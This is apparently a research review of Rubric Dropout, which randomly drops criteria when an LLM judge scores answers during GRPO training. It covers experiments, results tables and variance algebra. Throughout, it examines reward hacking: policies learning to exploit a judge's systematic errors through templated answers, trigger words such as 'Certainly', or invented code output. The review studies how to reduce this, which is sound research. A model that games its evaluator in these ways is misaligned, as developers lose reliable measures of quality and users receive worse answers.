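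In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) had the judge grade only half the criteria and came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full grading, averaged over four datasets. But they chose the criteria expected to reveal most about the differences between the current answers, and they replaced the weighted sum with a statistical estimate of quality. Their result shows that training can work with half the verdicts, but not that randomly chosen criteria would do as well.

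### Criteria judged together interfere

Shortening the list of criteria in a joint prompt can also change the verdicts on the criteria that remain. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures this effect by keeping the answer and one criterion fixed while changing the other criteria. Its four tests compare a criterion graded alone with the same criterion graded in a full list, compare smaller lists with larger ones, shuffle the order of the criteria, and add criteria from unrelated conversations.

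When Qwen3-32B judged HealthBench criteria both one at a time and in lists of up to ten, the two verdicts on a criterion matched 88.7% of the time. Every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations. Repeated grading under the same conditions agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation can't explain these differences. Just shuffling the list changed about one verdict in ten. The HealthBench test set had only about 50 conversations, but the same problem appeared with three other judges and on two other datasets.

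Shortening the list would not solve this problem, because Qwen3-32B's verdicts differed from the ones it gave when judging each criterion separately about as often with one other criterion in the prompt as with seven. If the mask removed criteria from the prompt, the verdict on the warning signs of a clot could change from step to step for an identical answer, depending on which other criteria the mask had kept. The answers in a group would still be judged against the same list, but their rewards would vary for reasons unrelated to their quality. This variation might make the judge's errors harder to exploit, or it might only add noise. Rubric Dropout always shows the judge the full list, so the variation does not arise.

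Dropped criteria can still affect the reward through the verdicts on the others. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that work with images, reports that a judge comparing two answers on several criteria in one pass becomes more likely to prefer the same answer on all of them. If a tidy layout also improved the verdicts on an answer's medical content, dropping the layout criterion would remove only part of the reward for tidiness.

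Separate calls would prevent this, but they don't clearly give better verdicts. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with joint and separate grading. Joint grading produced more tied rewards in seven of eight settings and made a 3-billion-parameter judge more lenient, especially towards criteria early or midway in the list. Yet the policies trained with joint grading were only slightly worse overall, and did better in 6 of 16 comparisons. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, separate calls instead lowered macro-F1 by 3.0 points on average when the judges explained their verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch found a significant difference in accuracy in only 4 of 27 comparisons, two favouring each method.

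Grading each criterion in a separate call would let the code skip the dropped criteria without affecting the other verdicts, because no verdict could depend on the mask. At Rao and Callison-Burch's prices, separate calls for half the criteria would cost roughly 10% to 40% less than a joint call for all of them. But their rubrics averaged only about five criteria. On a set with ten, separate grading cost more than twice as much as joint grading for two of the three judges, so grading half the criteria separately would save nothing with those judges. For rubrics as long as RubricHub's, Yang and colleagues' joint call is probably cheaper, even though half its verdicts go unused.

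### Other ways to choose what to drop

Criteria can also be dropped selectively rather than at random. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents, uses "discriminative dropout", which removes criteria that nearly every group passes. These criteria already have little influence on the update, so removing them does little to make a shortcut's reward less predictable.

Yang and colleagues suggest two untested changes to the random version. One gives each criterion its own dropout fraction $f_k$, set to zero for criteria that must always count. In the ankle example, an answer that omitted the warning signs would then be penalised under every mask. Different fractions would also change the rubric's balance, because criterion $k$ would have an average weight of $(1 - f_k)\,w_k$. A criterion that always counts would have twice the average weight of one with the same $w_k$ that counts half the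 time, unless the code divided each weight by $1 - f_k$. An exempt criterion would also become a stable target again, so exemption suits criteria that the judge grades accurately.

The other suggestion is to start with a high dropout fraction $f$ and lower it to zero during training, so that the policy finishes on the full rubric. But over-optimisation tends to appear late in training, when this schedule would offer the least protection. Raising $f$ over time would add the most randomness when a fixed rubric does the most harm, although training would then end with the most criteria missing from the reward.

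## What the first experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested Rubric Dropout on open Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each size they trained one policy on full rubrics, one at a dropout fraction of about 30% and one at about 50%. They did this in both medicine and science, for a total of 18 runs. Every run used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the training judge. The reference judge was a single model, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6. Mahmoud and colleagues had credited a criterion in their reference score only if all three models on their panel passed it, so Yang and colleagues' reference scores depend more on one model's quirks.

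The training prompts and rubrics came from RubricHub, whose science portion has 29,418 prompts with about 27 criteria each. The medical policies were tested on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts with about 12 physician-written criteria each. None of these prompts appears in the training data. The science policies were tested on research questions from *ResearchQA* (2025), which have about seven equally weighted criteria each. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, wrote those criteria from survey articles.

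RubricHub takes some of its science prompts from ResearchQA, so Yang and colleagues scored only the 368 of ResearchQA's 703 validation questions that never occur in training. The science test is still closer to its training data than the medical test is, but in both fields the test and training rubrics share no criteria. Both judges graded the test answers. If the training judge's score on the test rises while the reference score falls, the policy has learned ways to raise the training judge's score that also work on criteria it never trained on.

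### Training on the full rubric

Without dropout, the reference score rose and then fell in both medicine and science. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The judge gap grew from 29 to 44 points. The fall was much steeper in science, where the reference score dropped 21.5 points, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

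The training judge gave nearly full marks on the training prompts, with an average reward of 98.0% in medicine and 94.8% in science over steps 400 to 600. That left few differences in reward to determine the advantages, and with a weak judge, some of those differences come from its mistakes. This may be part of the reason further training did harm.

Both declines began roughly halfway through the first epoch, or pass through the training prompts, which ended around step 460. The policy had not yet seen any prompt twice, so it must have learned habits that raised its scores across many prompts, rather than tricks specific to one prompt's rubric. Yang and colleagues' account of generic criteria requires such habits.

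Training on RubricHub doesn't always end this way. Li and colleagues used a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and penalised overlong answers, and their policy's HealthBench score rose quickly and then levelled off. The HealthBench score also hardly fell after its peak in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong judge. Yang and colleagues trained only with gpt-4o-mini, so there was a lot of over-optimisation for dropout to prevent. Dropout could well help less with a better judge.

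### Scores with dropout

The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600. Scores and overclaim are percentages, and the judge gap is in percentage points.

| Policy size | Dropout | Medicine: reference score | Medicine: judge gap | Medicine: overclaim | Science: reference score | Science: judge gap | Science: overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
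| 8B | 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| 8B | 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| 4B | none | 23.2 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 41.6 | 46.6 | 46.7 |
| 4B | 30% | 23.9 | 43.2 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| 4B | 50% | 26.2 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 43.7 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| 1.7B | none | 16.3 | 50.0 | 57.6 | 34.4 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| 1.7B | 30% | 18.0 | 50.7 | 53.2 | 36.8 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| 1.7B | 50% | 16.3 | 52.5 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

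At 8 billion parameters, dropping half the criteria raised the medical score from 28.2% to 30.1% and the science score from 50.4% to 57.4%. Eleven of the twelve dropout runs in the table have a higher reference score than the run without dropout at the same size, and the twelfth ties. Overclaim is lower in all twelve. Neither dropout rate is consistently better, since 50% has the higher score in four of the six comparisons and 30% in the other two.

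A developer relying on the training judge would have missed the improvement. The training judge's score (the reference score plus the gap) lies between 86.7% and 87.6% for the three 8-billion-parameter science policies, and it is highest for the policy with the lowest reference score. The reward on the training prompts, measured with the full rubric, was also about the same with and without dropout. So the policies still learned to satisfy the criteria that the masks sometimes removed, at least by the training judge's standard. Yang and colleagues did not measure the full-rubric reward on unseen prompts from RubricHub, where dropout could still have slightly lowered it.

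Dropout had little effect on the best score a policy reached. In medicine, every dropout run's peak was within 0.9 points of the peak without dropout. In science, the peaks with dropout ranged from 0.6 points lower to 3.3 points higher. Dropout helped mostly after the peak, but it only reduced the decline. The 8-billion-parameter science policy trained with 50% dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

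Stopping early would have helped far more in that case. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late-training average of the best dropout run. Using the peak inflates the score slightly, but is unlikely to account for a ten-point gap. Dropout is therefore mainly of interest to developers who can't tell when to stop, because a reference judge is too expensive to run throughout training or no good one exists.

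The smallest policy did worst. In medicine, its judge gap grew from 50.0 points to 50.7 at 30% dropout and 52.5 at 50%, although overclaim fell. The two measures can part ways because HealthBench gives its criteria different weights, some of them negative. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sets out the scoring rule:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k \max(0, w_k)}$$

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so a yes verdict subtracts points. If the training judge misses a fault that the reference judge finds, the gap widens without any overclaim. ResearchQA has equal weights and no penalties, so the gap and overclaim are nearly equal in the science columns. Whatever the reason for the wider gap, the smallest medical policy had the same reference score at 50% dropout as without dropout.

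### Which criteria improved

Yang and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts on individual criteria at step 600, leaving out the penalties. Among the 8-billion-parameter policies, the training judge passed between 87% and 90% of criteria in every run. The reference judge passed 48.7% in medicine without dropout and 52.3% at 50% dropout. In science the figures were 46.0% and 53.4%. (The medical pass rates are much higher than the medical scores in the first table because they ignore penalties and count every criterion equally.)

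Both tests label their criteria by type, so the additional passes can be traced to particular types. The next table gives the percentage of criteria of each type that the reference judge passed.

| Type of criterion | 8B, none | 8B, 30% | 8B, 50% | 4B, none | 4B, 30% | 4B, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: clinical criteria | 50.2 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| Medicine: context awareness | 31.3 | 33.8 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 26.7 | 34.5 |
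| Medicine: communication | 35.4 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 36.9 |
| Science: comparisons | 41.9 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 | 34.5 |
| Science: limitations | 52.4 | 61.9 | 64.8 | 51.0 | 47.4 | 50.5 |
| Science: impact | 48.9 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 41.2 | 47.9 | 43.7 |
| Science: examples | 59.5 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 47.9 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
| Science: citations | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

At 8 billion parameters, dropout improved performance on some criteria much more than on others. Context awareness, which Yang and colleagues group with accuracy and completeness as clinical criteria, rose by 12.7 points at 50% dropout, while communication rose by only 0.5. In science, criteria that require a comparison or a discussion of limitations gained 12 to 14 points, and criteria that require an example gained about 4. The policies failed nearly all the criteria that require citing a particular study,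 because they could not look anything up. Yang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation first damages performance on the criteria that are hard to satisfy, and that dropout protects it.

The claim about hard criteria rests on one size of policy, because the 4-billion-parameter results don't support it. At 30% dropout, context awareness fell by 7.3 points, and at 50% it barely changed. In medicine at 50% dropout, communication gained 3.2 points, nearly as much as the clinical criteria, which gained 4.0. In science at 30%, the example criteria gained about as much as the comparison criteria, and the limitation criteria got worse. These figures come from a single checkpoint per run, so they are noisier than the late-training averages.

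### Better answers or slower training?

The gains may only reflect slower learning. Dropout makes the reward noisier, and a noisier reward may slow the policy down. If the policies trained with and without dropout follow the same path from improvement to decline, the slower one will look better at any given step after the peak because it is not as far along.

A small delay would be enough to explain the smaller loss in the 50% dropout run. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter science run lost 21.5 points over about 400 steps. If the decline was roughly steady, it had lost 16.4 points, the dropout run's full loss, by about step 505. A policy moving one sixth more slowly would reach that point at step 600 and would peak around step 240 instead of step 200. Yang and colleagues report that all three science runs peaked near step 200, but the evaluations were noisy and 20 steps apart, so a shift of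 that size would be easy to miss.

One way to allow for delay is to compare the runs at the same level of overclaim instead of the same step. If dropout only slowed the policy down, the reference scores should then be equal. In medicine, at 40% overclaim, the ordinary run scored 28.5% and the 50% dropout run scored 31.3%. In science, at 35% overclaim, they scored 50.8% and 52.5%. The dropout run still scored higher in both fields, but its lead in science was 1.7 points, compared with 7.0 over the last 200 steps, so most of the science gain could be due to delay.

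Even the remaining advantage is uncertain because it comes from comparing single runs at one overclaim level per field. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues plotted reference score against overclaim and reported that the curves with and without dropout overlapped. They acknowledged then that dropout might be an implicit form of early stopping.

The experiments also measured output entropy, which is how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next words. Late in training, the ordinary policy had low entropy and its answers looked like filled-in templates, while the dropout policies kept more variety. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which presents a method that changes the rubric during training, likewise reports that entropy declined steadily under a static rubric and was consistently higher under its own method. The templates fit the idea that the policy was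 exploiting generic criteria. But if entropy falls steadily during training, a slower policy would still have higher entropy at step 600, so the entropy results can't settle the question of delay either.

### How much do identical runs differ?

Two training runs with the same settings give different results, because chance affects which answers the policy samples and, with dropout, which criteria the masks keep. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of the 18 runs in the first table, the 4-billion-parameter medical run at 50% dropout. It scored 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second, compared with 23.2% for the policy trained without dropout.

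The table shows the first run, which scored 3 points above the baseline. This is the largest gain in medicine and the source of the abstract's "up to 3%" for HealthBench-Hard. A repeat run showed no gain. On average, the two runs scored about 1.5 points above the baseline, which was run only once and might have scored higher or lower a second time.

Other experiments suggest how large such differences usually are. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a policy of the same size on RubricHub's medical prompts three times without dropout, and the HealthBench scores were 30.8, 31.8 and 33.0. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most about half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement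 learning, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points. By its calculation, detecting a 5-point gain at that level of variation takes 16 runs, and a 2-point gain about 99.

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. The three scores from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which would reduce the number of runs needed for a 2-point gain to about 5. Yang and colleagues' repeated pair implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, which would require about 19 runs. Both estimates are very rough because they come from only two or three runs. With either one, the medical gains of 1.0 and 1.9 points at 8 billion parameters are too small to establish with single runs.

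Yang and colleagues also point to the consistency of their results. At 8 billion parameters, both dropout policies beat the ordinary one at every evaluation between steps 400 and 600, in both fields. But successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, so a run that was lucky at step 300 may still be ahead at step 600. *What Broke & Why* warns against using variation between checkpoints as a substitute for variation between runs.

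The science results are harder to attribute to chance. All six dropout runs beat the ordinary run of the same size, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. If dropout had no effect, the ordinary run would score lowest of the three a third of the time at each size, and lowest at all three sizes only once in 27 times. This is decent evidence that dropout has an effect in science, but the size of the effect is unclear. Nobody repeated a science run, and the scores fall so steeply that a chance difference in when the decline starts could move the late-training average by several points.

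Yang and colleagues explained in the earlier version that they couldn't repeat runs because they had only preemptible computing time, which a provider can withdraw at any moment. Repeats are feasible at these model sizes with steadier access. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports all training results as averages over five runs, for Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained on HealthBench's rubrics.

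### Does redrawing the mask matter?

Rubric Dropout bases the reward on part of each rubric and changes that part every time the prompt comes up. No run in the study used the same random half of each rubric throughout training, so the results can't separate the effect of using only part of the rubric from the effect of changing that part.

Redrawing a prompt's random mask each time it appears would be practically the same as keeping one mask per prompt during the first epoch, because each prompt appears only once. Redrawing could make a difference only after about step 460, when prompts began to repeat, and by step 600 only about 30% of them had received a second mask. Both 8-billion-parameter dropout policies were already ahead in both fields at step 400, so if that lead was real, redrawing can't have produced it.

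The argument about generic criteria doesn't depend on redrawing either. Over one epoch, deleting a random half of every rubric before training would make the reward for a generic habit just as irregular as Rubric Dropout does. Over many epochs, though, a policy trained on fixed halves could learn which criteria count for each prompt and neglect the rest.

Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two epochs, resuming each from its latest checkpoint. The reference scores before and after the restart differed by at most 0.7 points, so the interruption had little effect on the curves. But each prompt gets only two masks in two epochs, and there was no fixed-subset run for comparison. A lead in the second epoch could therefore come from scoring fewer criteria, from redrawing them, or from the lead the policy already had when the epoch began. A proper test would train for several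 epochs from the same starting model, with one set of runs keeping each prompt's first mask and another drawing a new one each time the prompt appears.

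## What random dropping does to reward noise

Single runs are not enough to show whether Rubric Dropout improves answers or only delays their decline, but some algebra limits the ways it could work. Yang and colleagues show that, until the last step of the advantage calculation, random dropping on average changes only the scale of the reward. It also adds noise, and the amount depends on how an answer earned its points.

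### Expected value and variance

The derivation covers the advantage before GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation. Criterion $k$ contributes to answer $i$ its weight times the difference between the answer's verdict and the group's mean verdict:

$$a_{k,i} = w_k\,(s_{k,i} - \bar s_k)$$

In the ankle example, two of the four answers, A and B, earn the 10 points for explaining the cause of the redness. The mean verdict is 0.5, so this criterion contributes +5 to A and B and −5 to C and D. An answer's contributions add up to its lead, which is its points minus the group's mean points. Answer A has 40 points and the mean is 25, so its lead is 15.

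Under a mask, only the kept criteria contribute, and the lead becomes $L_i = \sum_k m_k a_{k,i}$. Suppose the mask keeps each criterion independently with probability $1-f$. Then each $m_k$ has mean $1-f$ and variance $f(1-f)$, and adding up the criteria gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L_i] = (1-f)\sum_k a_{k,i}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[L_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k a_{k,i}^2$$

The first formula multiplies every answer's lead by the same factor. The second squares each contribution before adding them, so one large contribution produces more variance than several small ones with the same total. The table compares two answers, each with a 2-point lead, at a dropout fraction of 50%.

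| | One criterion contributes 2 | Four criteria contribute 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Lead on the full rubric | 2 | 2 |
| Mean lead under the masks | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.5 |

The first answer's lead is either 2 or 0, depending on one criterion. The second answer's lead is usually somewhere in between.

Real masks drop a fixed number of criteria, which leaves the means the same and changes the variances slightly. If a mask drops 15 of 30 criteria, the second answer's standard deviation is 0.47 instead of 0.5, while the first answer's is still 1. An answer that led by the same amount on all 30 criteria would have no noise, because every mask would keep 15 equal contributions.

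Yang and colleagues reason that noise slows learning, so a policy should learn a broad improvement faster than a shortcut that satisfies one criterion. But each training step covers many prompts, and each prompt has its own mask. The 29,418 science prompts took about 460 steps, or roughly 64 prompts per step. Suppose a generic habit gains 2 points through one criterion on all 64. Its average lead is 1, with a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{64}$, or about 0.13, so the masks add little noise to the reward for a habit that works everywhere. They would add much more for a shortcut that works on only one prompt, but over-optimisation began in these runs before any prompt came up twice. Noise is therefore a weak explanation for protection against generic shortcuts, which are the ones dropout is meant to discourage.

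### The best policy stays the same

The masks only multiply an answer's average points by $1-f$, so the policy that earns the most points on the full rubric also earns the most with dropout, even if it does so by exploiting the judge's errors. When the score is a weighted sum, the training objective that Yang and colleagues describe as an average over many smaller rubrics equals the original objective multiplied by $1-f$.

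Any benefit must therefore come from the noise, the division by the standard deviation, or the path the policy takes during training. The path can matter a lot because training usually stops long before the policy reaches the optimum. Early stopping, for example, also leaves the objective unchanged but affects where on that path the policy ends up.

### The comparison with neuron dropout

The name and the intuition come from neural networks. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) switched off a random set of a network's units for each training example, then used the whole network, with its weights scaled down, at test time. They argued that a unit has to learn something useful by itself if it can't rely on particular other units. Yang and colleagues use the analogy only as motivation, reasoning that a policy can't rely on any one criterion if that criterion is often dropped.

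The analogy fails at an important point, which linear regression makes easy to see. Srivastava and colleagues keep each input with probability $p$ and average the squared error over the random choices. The result is

$$\lVert y - pXw \rVert^2 + p(1-p)\,\lVert \Gamma w \rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the targets and $w$ the weights, and $\Gamma$ scales each weight by the size of its input. The first term is the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions, and it has the same form as the variance of the masked lead. It appears because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance.

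Neuron dropout thus penalises reliance on a few inputs. At $p = 0.5$, a prediction of 2 adds 1 to the expected loss if it comes from one input, but only 0.25 if it comes from four inputs of 0.5 each. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) finds an approximate penalty of this kind in a wider class of models, including logistic regression. A rubric reward is a plain sum with no squared term, so its average does not depend on the variance, and random dropping does not penalise a response whose lead comes from only a few criteria.

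Noise can affect training even when it doesn't change the objective. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) separated the effect of dropout's noise from the effect of its objective by training language models on the average loss over several random masks per update. This kept the expected objective of ordinary dropout but made the updates less noisy. Performance on held-out text got worse as they averaged over more masks. The four-mask version recovered when they added noise back to its updates. Even with 32 masks, however, the models overfitted less than models without dropout, because the objective still included the penalty.

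These results show that noise in the updates can reduce overfitting in supervised learning, but they don't show that it makes a judge harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues did not run a similar experiment for rubrics, though it would need no extra judge calls. The training code already has every verdict, so it could compute each answer's advantage under 32 masks and average the results. If averaging removed the benefit of dropout, noise would be the likely cause of that benefit. If the benefit remained, the division by the standard deviation would be a better explanation.

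Srivastava and colleagues report that neuron dropout also slows training, with networks typically taking two to three times as long, largely because the updates are noisy. They recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times higher to compensate. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate with and without dropout, so some slowing would be unsurprising, and the comparisons at matched overclaim don't rule it out.

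The variance $f(1-f)$ is largest at a dropout fraction of 50%, which was also the best fraction in medicine for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Yang and colleagues mention this agreement but do not rely on it. Their caution is justified because a higher fraction also shrinks the mean lead. The variance divided by the squared mean lead is proportional to $f/(1-f)$, which is 0.43 at 30%, 1 at 50% and 1.5 at 60%, so the noise relative to the lead keeps growing beyond 50%.

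### What standardisation changes

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also depends on the mask, so the simple rescaling no longer holds. Yang and colleagues note this limit but don't work out its consequences. An invented example with a group of two answers shows one of them. The first answer satisfies only a criterion of weight 3, and the second satisfies only a criterion of weight 1. The answer with more points gets an advantage of +1, and the other gets −1. If the mask drops each criterion independently half the time, the four combinations of kept and dropped criteria are equally likely.

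| Criteria kept | First answer's advantage |
|---|---|
| Both | +1 |
| Only the criterion of weight 3 | +1 |
| Only the criterion of weight 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 |
| **Average** | **+0.25** |

On the full rubric, the first answer's advantage is +1. If the two answers differed only on the criterion of weight 3, the masks would halve its average advantage to +0.5, as the simple formula predicts. The second criterion lowers the average further, to +0.25. It can't change the advantages on the full rubric, because the heavier criterion always outweighs it, but under the masks it decides the ranking a quarter of the time, so lighter criteria gain influence.

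The effect is milder in larger groups. Averaged over all ten masks that drop two of the five ankle criteria, answer A's advantage falls from +1.34 on the full rubric to +1.23, and answer B's falls from +0.45 to +0.37. Answer B loses proportionally more because it omits the warning signs, and that criterion counts for more when the mask removes some of the criteria B satisfies. The change is an improvement here, but it might not be in a rubric where the lighter criterion rewards a tidy layout.

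*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO's advantage estimate is biased even without dropout because it divides by the standard deviation, whereas subtracting the mean reward of the other answers gives an unbiased estimate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) note more generally that two kinds of noise can give the same expected rewards but different expected advantages.

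Standardisation also lets dropout favour broad improvements on average. If the answers in a group differ on only one criterion, GRPO turns that difference into full-sized advantages, however small the criterion's weight. The advantages would be the same if the answers differed on five criteria with the same pattern of verdicts. So on the full rubric, the advantages don't show whether an answer leads on one criterion or several.

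Independent masks at 50% halve the average advantages in the first group, because half the masks remove the only criterion on which the responses differ. In the second group, the average advantages fall by only about 3%, the share of masks that drop all five criteria. The policy therefore learns from the narrow difference at half speed and from the broad one at nearly full speed. These reductions are in the average, so they don't cancel out over 64 prompts as the noise does.

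The effect should be strongest late in training, when answers differ on only a few criteria, which is also when dropout helped in the experiments. This makes standardisation a more plausible explanation than noise, though still a speculative one. The effect has two limits. The policy would also learn half as much from answers that differ only in whether they list the warning signs of a clot, and the ankle shortcut that satisfies five wording and formatting criteria would lose almost nothing. The explanation can be tested because some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. If dropout works mainly through standardisation, it should help much less with those variants.

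### Random and systematic judge errors

A mask removes correct and incorrect verdicts alike and corrects none of them, so dropout does not make the judge more accurate. If the judge's errors are random, it makes the reward less accurate. Suppose each verdict has an independent error with variance 0.09, which is what a judge has if it flips one verdict in ten at random. For equally weighted criteria, the standard deviation of the reward's error is

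$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of criteria that count. With 30 criteria this is 5.5 points out of 100, and with 15 it is 7.7 points.

Errors on different criteria are unlikely to be fully independent, because the judge reads the same answer for each one. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.1, the reward's error would be 10.8 points with 30 criteria and 12.0 with 15. Adding more criteria could never bring it below 9.5 points, because averaging can't remove the part of the error that all the criteria share.

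Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a related correlation, between a checker's errors on different answers to the same prompt. It was 0.53 in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, so eight answers carry about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. Differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of the correlation, and results for rule-based checkers may not apply to rubric judges. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that errors average out within a group.

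Systematic errors do not average out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, among answers of the same true quality, it does not depend on the prompt or the answer. An error is systematic if it does, for example if it depends on a keyword or a format. If a confident tone makes a judge 10 percentage points more likely to pass every criterion, confident answers score about 10 points too high, whether 30 criteria count or 15. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors like this one, but not random errors.

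Grading the same answer several times does not fully separate the two kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues had judges grade each answer on each criterion five times, and measured how often the verdicts agreed separately from how often they were right. Low agreement is a sign of random error. High agreement with low accuracy means that the judge repeats its mistakes, but those mistakes could still be scattered across answers, and a policy can exploit them only if they follow a feature it can learn to produce.

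### What happens when a shortcut pays only sometimes

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems. One of the two small models they trained, the Qwen3-1.7B base model, solved 85.6% of the problems on the first try after training with the perfect checker. It still solved 82.2% when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random. It solved only 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python". In the "python" run, the model had learned to write code-like text and make up the output.

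In the experiment closest to dropping a criterion, the checker applied its faulty rule only some of the time. When "python" earned false credit 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word at all, and training went almost as well as with the perfect checker.

In the arithmetic experiment, the shortcut earned the reward only half the time but correct answers earned it every time, so solving the problem earned more on average. Rubric Dropout also rewards a shortcut only half the time, but the experiment does not clearly support it, because it drops every criterion equally often and so gives good answers no such advantage. To create that advantage, the mask would have to drop exploitable criteria more often than the rest, and a developer would first have to know which ones they are.

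In another experiment, closer to what dropout does from step to step, Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with the perfect one, so the shortcut earned nothing on some steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten avoided most of the harm from "Certainly", but preventing the collapse with "python" required it on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Yang and colleagues' results look similar in one respect, because with dropout the reference judge passed more criteria but the training judge's pass rate hardly changed. However, dropping a generic criterion on some steps is a much weaker correction than using a perfect checker, because the same training judge still grades everything else.

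### Does noise help or harm GRPO?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. Their main conclusion is that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but false credit that the policy can learn to trigger can stop or reverse progress.

In theory, random errors by the judge multiply the learning signal by the difference between its pass rates on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria (the $T - F$ of the earlier formula), just as dropout multiplies it by $1-f$. As long as this factor is positive, the policy can reach the same final quality, but more slowly. In practice, training ends before it catches up. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write code, with five runs per setting. Gupta and Joshi report that its pass rate was 20.8% with correct rewards and about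 15% when random errors reduced the factor to 0.3.

Models also differ widely in how much noise they tolerate. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less than 4 points on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, but a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points across the models in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025).

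*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the claim that this training is robust to noise, and argues that a noisy dataset in earlier work still contained many correct labels. The wrong labels in the 2026 paper came from the model's mistakes and are therefore systematic, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of random masks.

Plesner and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to testing a shared mask. They trained models to write short programs and rewarded each program for the share of its three unit tests that it passed, much like a rubric with three equal criteria. They flipped test results at random 10% of the time, in four patterns, and evaluated the models using the correct results. The table shows the score at the end of training, where 1 is perfect.

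| What the noise flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| All results for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |

In both models, noise that affected the whole group did less harm than noise that affected answers separately. This is consistent with the reason for using one mask for the whole group, although most noisy settings had only one or two runs.

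Flipping one test's results for the whole group is the nearest equivalent to dropping a criterion, though it is more disruptive because it rewards the answers that failed. By the same variance calculation as before, flipping a test 10% of the time adds as much noise relative to the signal as dropping a criterion 36% of the time. So the noise was about as strong as in Rubric Dropout at common settings, and it brought no visible gain. But the tests were accurate, so there was little over-optimisation for noise to prevent. Plesner and colleagues say they did not test whether noise improves generalisation.

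Over-optimisation appeared when a judge replaced the tests. The reward from a 4-billion-parameter judge kept rising while the policy's real score peaked at 0.704 and then fell. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 0.871. Combining the weaker judge with randomly dropped tests would show whether noise helps against a judge that a policy can exploit. The unit tests would measure quality much more reliably than a second judge.

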